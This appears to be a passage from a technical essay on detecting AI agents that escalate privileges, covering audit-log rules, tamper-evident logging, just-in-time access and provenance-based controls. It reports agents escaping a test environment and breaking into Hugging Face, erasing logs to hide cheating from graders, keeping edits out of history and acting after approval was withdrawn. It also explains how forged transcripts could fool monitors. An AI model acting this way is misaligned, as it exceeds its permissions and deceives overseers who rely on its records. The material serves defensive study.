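Nobody will read every entry, so an operator needs a rule that picks out the suspicious ones. Let $t_g$ be the time at which an account receives a privilege and $t_w$ the time at which it loses the same privilege. The rule raises an alarm if

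$$0 < t_w - t_g \le W,$$

where $W$ is a time window that the operator chooses. It then collects every protected operation that the account carried out between the two entries. In the invented log the gap is 19 seconds, so any window longer than that would catch it.

Unlike snapshots, this rule catches even the shortest escalations. An agent can avoid the rule by keeping its access for longer than $W$, but that gives snapshots more time to catch it. The rule can't raise an alarm until the agent gives up the access, and by then the agent has read the tables. The rule also misses a token that expires, unless the log records the expiry as a withdrawal.

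Security companies already publish rules of this kind, though they wrote them with human intruders in mind. In its guidance for Entra, its service for managing accounts, Microsoft advises security teams to look for accounts created and deleted in under 24 hours. It rates the pattern as high risk and links to a template for Sentinel, its log-analysis product. Microsoft explains that this behaviour "removes visible markers from the directory", which is why a final-state check can miss it.

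Managed Sentinel's *Alert 121* is closer to episode A. It flags an account that joins a privileged group and leaves soon afterwards. Its severity is low, and approved testing is a known source of false alarms. Palo Alto Networks' *User added to a group and removed* covers a similar pattern over a ten-hour test period and is rated "informational". The ratings are probably low because approved work often produces the same log entries. For example, an administrator who follows MITRE's advice to drop elevated privileges immediately will set off such a rule every time.

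An intruder can also restore a whole machine instead of one setting. MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, has an entry on reverting a cloud instance, which means returning a rented virtual machine to an earlier saved copy to remove evidence. Any log stored only on that machine would revert too. According to the entry, preventive controls can't easily stop this technique because restoring a saved copy is an ordinary system feature.

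MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for Modify Cloud Compute Infrastructure* (2025) relies on the cloud provider's log instead. It recommends looking for a restore by a new or rarely used account or from an unusual location, or a saved copy that someone creates and restores within minutes. The last is another pairing rule. Each security team sets its own time window and can exclude approved automation.

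### Records that the agent can edit

Programmers often use a project's Git history to find out who changed what, but it isn't an audit log. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, note that Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete or overwrite. Git also doesn't track files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore, which are often the sensitive ones. An agent may also keep its edits out of the history, as an early version of Mythos Preview took steps to do.

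Asking the agent what happened isn't much more reliable. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the reports of actual or demonstrated harm that showed how the agent reacted, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account in 11%.

An agent's transcript resembles an audit log because it lists every command in order. In an October 2026 study, Li and colleagues tested whether three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) protect their transcripts. With permission checks bypassed, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own. The attempt failed in Gemini CLI only because a filter rejected the form of the command, and nothing protected the file itself. These tests show what the software allows, but they don't measure how often an agent would choose to rewrite its transcript.

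Li and colleagues then added a forged record to a saved session and resumed it. Each of the three products loaded the forgery as a message from the user in all eight runs. They ignored a wrongly formatted record in all six runs, so they check a record's format but not where it came from.

An agent that can edit its transcript could insert a message in which the user approves administrator access. A later reader, or a monitor that relies on the user's messages, might then mistake episode A for episode C. Li and colleagues didn't test this, but they found that resuming a session doesn't bring back its earlier permission mode, which limits what a forged record can do by itself. They recommend keeping an append-only log of every tool call outside the agent, linking each action to the input that led to it.

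### A journal that shows only the net change

YoloFS, a filesystem built by Zhong and colleagues, keeps part of such a record. It sits between the agent and the user's files and holds the agent's changes in a separate store until the user accepts them. When the agent first changes a file, or deletes or renames one, YoloFS records the action and what was there before in a journal. The agent can't reach the journal because the agent's commands run inside YoloFS and the journal is stored underneath it.

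At the end, however, YoloFS shows the user a summary of the net changes, listing which files are new, modified, deleted or renamed. If the agent creates a file, uses it and deletes it, the journal records each change but the summary omits the file. A reviewer reading the summary therefore sees only the difference between the starting and final states, even though the journal contains the evidence.

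The journal isn't a complete list of operations either. After the first change to a file, further writes to it leave no entry until the next snapshot, which YoloFS normally takes after each command. Reads appear only if YoloFS refused them or asked the user about them. In episode B, the journal would therefore omit the read of the secret if the user's rules allowed access to that file. YoloFS also clears the journal if the user rejects the session's changes, even though an investigator might want it then.

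These choices suit a tool for undoing mistakes. YoloFS also lists the changes after each command, and Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage without help in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. A reviewer investigating an escalation would need the log entries in order, including those that cancel each other out.

### Hash chains and append-only storage

A log outside the agent's reach is still a file that somebody could alter. A hash chain makes alterations detectable by including the fingerprint of everything before an entry in that entry's own fingerprint:

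1. The logging program starts with a fixed value, $h_0$.
2. When it writes entry $e_i$, it joins the previous hash to the new entry and hashes the result:
$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i).$$
3. At intervals, it sends the latest hash to a separate computer.
4. To check the log, an auditor repeats the calculation from the start and compares the result with the hash on the separate computer.

If someone changes entry 812 so that it no longer mentions payroll, $h_{812}$ changes, and so does every hash after it. The third step is essential because anyone who can rewrite the whole file can also recalculate all the hashes, and then only the copy elsewhere won't match.

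In 1999, the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a design for machines that an intruder might take over between such copies. The machine starts with a secret key $k_1$, which a trusted computer also has. It uses the current key to produce a code for each entry, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one:

$$k_{i+1} = H(k_i).$$

An intruder who takes over the machine at entry 900 finds $k_{900}$ but can't reverse the hash to work out $k_{811}$, so it can't forge a valid code for entry 811. The trusted computer has $k_1$, so it can calculate every later key and check the codes.

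The design protects the record of the escalation better than the record of what the agent did with its new privileges. Suppose the log in episode A is on the same machine as the database, and the administrator role gives the agent control of that machine. If the logging program writes entry 811 before the role takes effect, the agent can't alter that entry undetected. But it could read the current key and write false versions of entries 812 to 814, or stop the logging program.

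A simple chain is also slow to check, because an auditor has to work through every later entry to verify an old one against the latest hash. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach solved this in 2009 with a tree. The program hashes entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, covers the whole log. For a log of a million entries, the proof that it contains a particular entry needs only about 20 other hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A second kind of proof shows that yesterday's log is the beginning of today's, so an operator can't rewrite old entries without being detected once an auditor has received the root.

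Hash chains and trees reveal tampering but don't prevent it. Append-only storage prevents it by accepting new entries and blocking attempts to overwrite or delete old ones, usually until a set date. This works only if the agent can't gain control of the account that manages the storage.

None of these methods can prove that the log is complete. The hashes depend only on the entries the program wrote, so the chain is valid even if other events happened. If the database doesn't log reads, the chain for episode A will verify without 812 and 813. Numbering the entries doesn't help either, because an unrecorded event leaves no gap in the numbers. The best available test is to compare two records from different sources, such as the commands the agent sent and the requests the database received.

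### What OpenAI could reconstruct

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's later technical report includes a timeline, mostly precise to the minute, that runs from 07:59 UTC on 20 April, when agents first wrote a file to an internal package server, to 20 July. According to the timeline, agents first left each other a message on that server at 17:06 on 12 May and created two administrator accounts at 20:28 and 20:37 on 26 June.

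The records were detailed, but people were slow to understand them. Responders found an unauthorised account on 5 July, nine days after the agents created the two administrator accounts. The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not link it to its agents until 20 July.

Missing records explain only part of the delay. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to the test but advised that it didn't have to stop. It continued until the package server failed on 4 July. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

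Investigators needed records from both OpenAI and Hugging Face to make the connection. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and in its own investigation it had found the name of OpenAI's server and the outside storage account that the agents had used.

Two entries resemble a grant of privileges and its withdrawal. At 16:35 on 19 July, agents created a pod, a unit of running software, with high privileges on OpenAI's systems, and they created a second one soon afterwards. At 17:11, somebody deleted agent-created pods and cleaned up. The timeline doesn't identify who did this, so it could have been a response by staff or possibly concealment by agents. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, too late to check the deleted pods' settings, but the log still showed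 that the pods had existed.

OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that automated graders wouldn't notice their cheating. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. This suggests that keeping logs outside the agent's reach helps, although a completely successful attempt might have gone unnoticed.

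### What logging costs

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes prices that make the choice between a log and a snapshot unusually concrete. Its AWS Config service records how each resource in an account, such as a virtual machine, is configured. Under continuous recording, it saves an item whenever a change occurs, for $0.003 each. Under periodic recording, it saves at most one item per resource every 24 hours, for $0.012. The costs for 100 resources are:

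| Changes per resource per day | Continuous | Periodic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.30 | $1.20 |
| 4 | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| 10 | $3.00 | $1.20 |

In the last row, which is AWS's own example, periodic recording saves $1.80 a day but keeps one item for every ten changes. If an agent raises its access at noon and restores it a minute later, a single daily item can't contain both settings. If each change of access produced one item, continuous recording would cost $0.006 for episode A and $0.072 for D. Storage and automated checks of the items cost extra.

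A log's size depends mostly on how much detail it includes. For the training run of 8 million steps discussed earlier, one 300-byte entry per step takes up 2.4 GB. If a typical command opened 500 files and each one got its own entry, the log would take up 1.2 TB, and a reviewer would have far more to search.

Logging doesn't have to slow the agent down much. On a 1 GB test file, YoloFS read and wrote data at speeds within about 2% of the ordinary filesystem's. But its journal leaves out most reads and repeated writes, so this test doesn't show how much a complete log would slow the agent down.

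Detailed logs also create a privacy problem. Li and colleagues found that content an agent had fetched was still in the transcript after the task in all 15 runs, and that deleting one of an agent's saved notes left a copy in the transcript. If a log of episode B included the result of the read, everyone with access to the log could see the secret. Recording which file the agent read, but not its contents, would avoid this.

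Deleting old log entries protects privacy and saves storage, but investigators may need entries from months earlier. Entra keeps its audit logs for 30 days unless the customer exports them. Under that limit, OpenAI's investigators would have had no entries from before 20 June when they looked on 20 July, but their timeline starts 91 days before that date.

The largest burden may be the staff time needed to review alarms. Suppose a company has 300 approved short privilege elevations a day and each one sets off the pairing rule. At two minutes per alarm, reviewing them would take ten hours a day. If staff stop reviewing them, nobody will find a real violation in the log until something else goes wrong. A model can review the entries first, as OpenAI's monitor does with transcripts.

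### The five episodes in a log

| Episode | Log entries | Alarms from the pairing rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 |
| B | 3, or 2 if the system doesn't log reads | 1 |
| C | 4, the same as A's | 1, which is false |
| D | 36 | 12, or none if the rule covers only administrator roles |
| E | None in the environment's own log | None |

In B, the rule works even if the log leaves out the read, because the agent still raised and lowered its access. The investigator would know that the agent had administrator access for one step but not which secret it read. The safe response would be to replace every password and key an administrator could have seen. Logging the read might have avoided that work, which is substantial.

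Whether an alert catches D depends on how the operator writes the rule. *Alert 121* watches privileged groups, and level 2 might not count as one. Covering every level would catch D but would also add many alarms from ordinary work. A second rule that counted the pairs within each episode would distinguish an agent that raised its access twelve times from one that did so once.

E leaves entries only in the outside service's log. The operator may be able to obtain them, and a pairing rule would work on them as it does for A. But someone has to collect that log routinely, because E ends without a break-in or an alarm to prompt a request for it. OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings only after a break-in and an alarm.

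## Telling permitted elevation from unpermitted

In episodes A and C, the agent sends the same commands and the system responds in the same way. If $\tau$ is the trajectory and a detector computes a verdict $g(\tau)$ from nothing else, then

$$\tau_A = \tau_C \quad \Longrightarrow \quad g(\tau_A) = g(\tau_C).$$

The detector must flag both episodes or neither. Flagging both would penalise C, where the agent follows good security practice by taking administrator access with permission and giving it up when finished. Flagging neither would miss A.

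The only difference is the user's approval in C, which a detector has to find outside the commands. Auto mode checks the user's messages for it, but in most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had misjudged what the user had agreed to. Recording each approval explicitly would reduce how much a detector has to infer.

### Defences that lack the approval

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how badly a defence can do without this information. It examines agents that run on a user's own computer and keep their memory, instructions and configuration in ordinary files. The agents have to update some of these files as they work, so an attacker who takes control of an agent, for example through instructions hidden in a web page, can use the same permissions to corrupt them. The study defines 23 types of attack, which differ in target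 file, operation and size of change. It also includes four ordinary workloads: coding, knowledge work, operations and general assistance.

The researchers first tried to protect an agent's memory file by making it read-only. This stopped direct edits, but the agent could still delete or replace the file. It could also give itself write permission again, itself a small escalation, and then edit the file. Three stronger Linux controls blocked all six operations in the test, but they also blocked an update the operator had approved.

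Detection had a similar problem. The table compares five of the detectors. A system call is a request from a program to the operating system.

| Detector | Evidence it uses | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Changed files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Events that match fixed rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
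| UNICORN | Links between programs and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| CART | Features of each write, such as its size | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE detected file changes whether or not they were attacks, so it flagged exactly the 32 of 60 ordinary runs that changed the agent's own files. STIDE caught every attack, but it was only about 1.03 times as likely to raise an alarm during an attack as during ordinary work, so an alarm was almost no evidence of an attack. CART raised few false alarms, but it could assess only 23 of the 55 attacks and caught 27% of all attacks.

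In all 21 attacks and all 21 matching ordinary runs, the operating system's records identified the changed file and showed that the agent had changed it. In a further test, backups stored out of the agent's reach restored the files after all eight attacks, but restoring an old copy discards any legitimate work done since the copy was made.

I wouldn't apply these error rates to permission changes. Agents update their memory constantly but seldom need to change their own permissions, so a detector for permission changes should raise fewer false alarms. An operating system can also forbid an agent to change permissions at all, which would prevent A but make C impossible. A control still cannot separate an approved operation from an unapproved one if it receives the same information about both. Chen and colleagues suggest putting a boundary around updates to an agent's files, such as a trusted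 program that makes the approved ones. Just-in-time access puts a similar boundary around privileges.

### How just-in-time access works

With just-in-time access, an agent has only its ordinary privileges until a separate service lends it another for a stated purpose and a limited time. Companies already use such services for their staff. As *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes them, they check a person's identity or approval ticket and then open a session that ends after a set time. For the agent in episode C, the process might be:

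1. The agent asks for the administrator role on the sales database for ten minutes, to repair the weekly report.
2. The database's owner approves the request, or a written policy does so automatically.
3. The service assigns the role and records the approver, the agent, the episode, the purpose and the expiry time.
4. The agent carries out its two protected operations.
5. The service withdraws the role when the agent returns it or the ten minutes run out.

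The agent needs a way to identify itself before it has any grant. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends a credential that only proves the agent's identity, so that holding it doesn't give access to everything.

C no longer looks like A, because the agent in A changes its role without going through the service:

| Entry in the record | Episode A | Episode C |
|---|---|---|
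| Who assigned the role | The agent | The access service |
| Approved by | Nobody | The database's owner |
| Purpose | None | Repair the weekly report |
| Expiry | None | Ten minutes after the grant |
| Protected operations | 2 | 2 |

The grant also gives the number of extra levels authorised at each step, which the trajectory measures lacked. With those levels subtracted, A still has a total of 24 and C has zero. The log rule that pairs each grant of a role with its withdrawal can also skip any pair that the service approved. In the earlier example, reviewing 300 approved elevations a day took ten hours. If clerical errors left 1% of them without a matching approval, staff would spend six minutes a day reviewing three false alarms.

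An elevation is permitted only if a single grant covers the agent, the privilege and the time. Suppose one grant lets the report agent read the payroll table until 09:10, and another makes a different agent an administrator until 09:30. If the report agent becomes an administrator at 09:14, a program might check separately whether any grant covers that agent, whether any covers the administrator role and whether any is still valid. All three checks would pass, although nobody had agreed to make the report agent an administrator. Santos-Grueiro calls this mistake evidence pooling and requires a single valid approval for the exact action at the moment it takes effect.

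The service also has to enforce withdrawals of approval, because agents often carry on without permission. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which the approval, or a fact it depended on, changed partway through. Without any signal, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. A notice of the change cut these figures to 1 and 0. With a tool for checking the current status instead, GPT-5.6 Sol made 2 unauthorised changes, while Sonnet seldom used the tool and made 22. In a separate test on three τ-bench tasks, the benchmark gave full marks to changes that agents made after losing their approval.

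### Delay, fatigue and over-broad grants

An automatic check takes very little time. Santos-Grueiro's added less than a millisecond on average to requests that took about 50. People are much slower, and their delays affect what training rewards. In the earlier example, an agent succeeds 50% of the time with its ordinary access and 90% with administrator access. If the service promptly approves 80% of its requests, asking earns

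$$0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.82$$

on average, which is close to the 0.88 for escalating without permission and restoring the settings. If approvals arrive too late to use, asking earns only 0.5. Even a fast service doesn't remove the incentive after a refusal, when the agent can earn 0.5 by accepting the decision or 0.88 by going around it.

Frequent requests also tire the people who approve them, as with the Claude Code users who accepted 93% of permission prompts. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose giving agents a budget of points, so that the owner has to decide only when it runs short. Each extra privilege uses points for every minute the agent holds it. The example weights are 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, and repeated requests increase the number of points used. More powerful privileges also expire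 sooner, after at most 60 minutes for reading, 20 for writing and about 7 for administering.

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a simulated attack in which a hidden instruction leads an agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gains access to eight private projects before its budget runs too low for a ninth. The owner then receives one request covering 22 projects instead of 22 separate prompts, which makes it easier to notice that something is odd. A fixed rule, rather than the budget, prevents publication by forbidding any session to combine untrusted text, private data and a public channel. The rule still applies after the agent's access to the private data has ended, because the agent may retain what it read. Parkinson and colleagues advise building the explanation for the owner from the service's own records, since an attacker may control what the agent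 writes. They haven't yet tested whether real agents would use such a budget sensibly.

Over-broad grants are harder to avoid because somebody has to predict what a task will need. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether a model could choose from fifteen permissions after reading a description of the task. On 100 test tasks, the results were:

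| Model | Tasks with an unnecessary permission | Tasks missing a necessary one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |
| RoBERTa-large, a small model trained for this job | 23% | 21% |

Before the experiment, Noyan set two requirements for practical use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a necessary permission, and precision, roughly the share of granted permissions that were necessary, had to be at least 0.90. No setting of either model met both.

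Permissions can be too coarse. One permission to read a database may cover both the sales figures and the payroll. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends narrower grants, such as read-only access to particular rows. That helps when the owner knows which rows the agent needs, but a stated purpose, such as "repair the weekly report", is difficult to turn into a limit the database can enforce. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that services have no widely adopted vocabulary for the purposes people approve.

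### Blocking actions by who influenced them

Another approach is to trace where an agent's instructions and information came from and block actions with unsuitable origins. SEAgent, the access control framework that Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, does this with labels and rules:

1. It labels tools, agents and databases, for example by how sensitive a tool is and whether an information source is trusted.
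2. While the agents work, it draws a graph of the information passing between them, their tools and their databases.
3. Before a tool runs, it compares the path leading to that tool with a list of forbidden patterns. One pattern is unfiltered outside information reaching a sensitive tool that changes something.
4. It blocks the action, asks the user or allows the action, depending on the rule. If no rule matches, the action runs.

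On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in data that agents read, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. On a benchmark of ordinary tasks, SEAgent raised no false alarms when a task needed one or two tools, and its false-alarm rate was about 5% when a task needed more. The two false alarms both came after an agent consulted Wikipedia, which was labeled "unfiltered".

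These tests did not cover episode A, because the framework assumes that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts them. If the agent in A acts on its own initiative and has read nothing untrusted, none of the published rules matches, and SEAgent allows both A and C. If the agent has consulted Wikipedia first, SEAgent blocks both. An operator could add a rule that makes SEAgent ask the user about every role change, and the user's answers would then distinguish A from C. But the user can also choose "always allow this pattern", which creates a permanent exception, so SEAgent could allow a later episode like A without asking.

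Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, published a stricter rule in November. Let $I$ be everyone whose information influenced an action $a$, and let $P(u,a)$ mean that person $u$ currently has permission to take that action. Conflux allows the action only if

$$P(u,a) \quad \text{for every } u \in I.$$

Suppose Ava asks an agent to create an event, which she has permission to do. If a document from an outsider who lacks that permission also influenced the agent, Conflux blocks the action. Nobody has to determine whether the document contained a hidden instruction. Each new source can only reduce what the agent may do, so the agent may be able to complete a sensitive action before reading the outsider's document, but would be blocked if it read the document first.

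Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that this rule prevents escalation, in their sense of the word, under five assumptions:

- Every action with an outside effect goes through Conflux.
- The records identify everyone who influenced the action, including the authors of any copied text.
- The software applies the rule correctly.
- It rechecks permissions immediately before the action, and the action that runs is the one it checked.
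- The set of people who influenced the action is known and isn't empty.

Accurate records of influence are probably the hardest to guarantee. In one example, an attacker controls a gateway that delivers one person's message and holds back another's. The attacker has influenced the agent without writing anything, so the records omit the attacker and the proof no longer applies.

Conflux blocks A's reads of the off-limits tables if the user has no permission to read them. If she owns the database, Conflux may allow the reads even though she asked only for a repaired report, because the rule checks what she is permitted to do rather than what she requested. Conflux's separate consent check could close this gap if somebody records the consent. Conflux could also wrongly block C if the user has no permission herself but her manager has approved the agent's access. It doesn't yet let one person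 lend permission to another while an agent is running, so the approval must appear in the company's ordinary permission system.

There is little evidence so far of how Conflux performs in practice. Its formal tests covered small models of the system, and its runs on AgentDojo only read data, so they contained no harmful changes for Conflux to block.

### Approvals that go out of date

A correct approval can become wrong before the agent acts on it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 by itself. It approves one for $4,800, but a revised estimate then raises the loss to $7,200. The paper's control program records the facts behind each approval and checks them for changes immediately before payment. Here it would hold the payment and send the claim to a senior reviewer.

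The program was tested in October on 42 scripted cases, which included 23 actions that should not have gone ahead given how the case ended. A comparison system that never rechecked an approval let 15 of them take effect. With rechecking, one did, because the facts changed after the agent sent the action but before it was complete. Rechecking also made more work for people, who received 14 of the 43 proposed actions instead of 5.

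The comparison was deliberately easy to beat, and Bhadane and colleagues wrote the cases themselves. A system that checked current policy at the time of each action might have caught many of the same problems. The fall from 15 to 1 shows that the program does what its designers specified, but not how much a company that already makes such checks would benefit.

Under this design, a change to a fact invalidates the old approval, even if the fact later returns to its original value. The control program detects such changes by reading a log of every change between approval and payment. A program that compared only the values at approval and payment would miss a temporary change, just as a final-state check misses episode A.

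### Whether strict grants make detection unnecessary

If agents could get extra privileges only from a careful access service, that could reduce the need for snapshots, monitors and logs, because an agent can't misuse access it doesn't have, whatever its intentions. On Noyan's scale, which weights permissions by risk, giving an agent all fifteen permissions scores 31 per task, while the unnecessary permissions that RoBERTa-large granted averaged 0.63.

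But software can apply a grant incorrectly. In most of the security advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected, the product did something that the approval didn't cover. Some products showed the user a command but left out part of what would run. Another ran commands from a different folder than the one the user had trusted. While these flaws existed, an unauthorised action would have looked like episode C in the record of approvals, and only a record of what ran could have revealed the difference. An agent may also find a way around the access service, as the early version of Mythos Preview did with its file restriction. The service then has no entry for the escalation, so an operator has to find it by comparing the permissions in force with the grants.

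An over-broad grant hides misuse similarly. Suppose the owner in C approves full administrator access for ten minutes, and the agent also reads a table that has nothing to do with the report. The grant is valid and the agent returns the role on time, so matching grants against role changes raises no alarm. A monitor or reviewer would have to compare the read with the stated purpose to catch the misuse. A shorter grant wouldn't help much, since an agent can read a secret in a single step, as in B.

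Episode E is the hardest case for strict grants because a service can account only for the access it has issued. Parkinson and colleagues list several kinds of access it may miss, including credentials stored inside tools and access through "confused deputies", more privileged programs that an agent persuades to act for it. Ji and colleagues demonstrated the second kind with a search agent that had no access to a smart lock but asked another agent to open the door, and that agent did. SEAgent can block this request because both agents appear in its graph, but a role change inside an outside service may not appear there. Conflux's proof doesn't cover such a change either if the action bypasses Conflux.

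Strict grants would prevent E if the access service issued the only credentials for the outside service and none of them allowed the agent to change its own role. An operator who can't guarantee both conditions needs to collect the outside service's log and compare the role changes recorded there with the approved grants.
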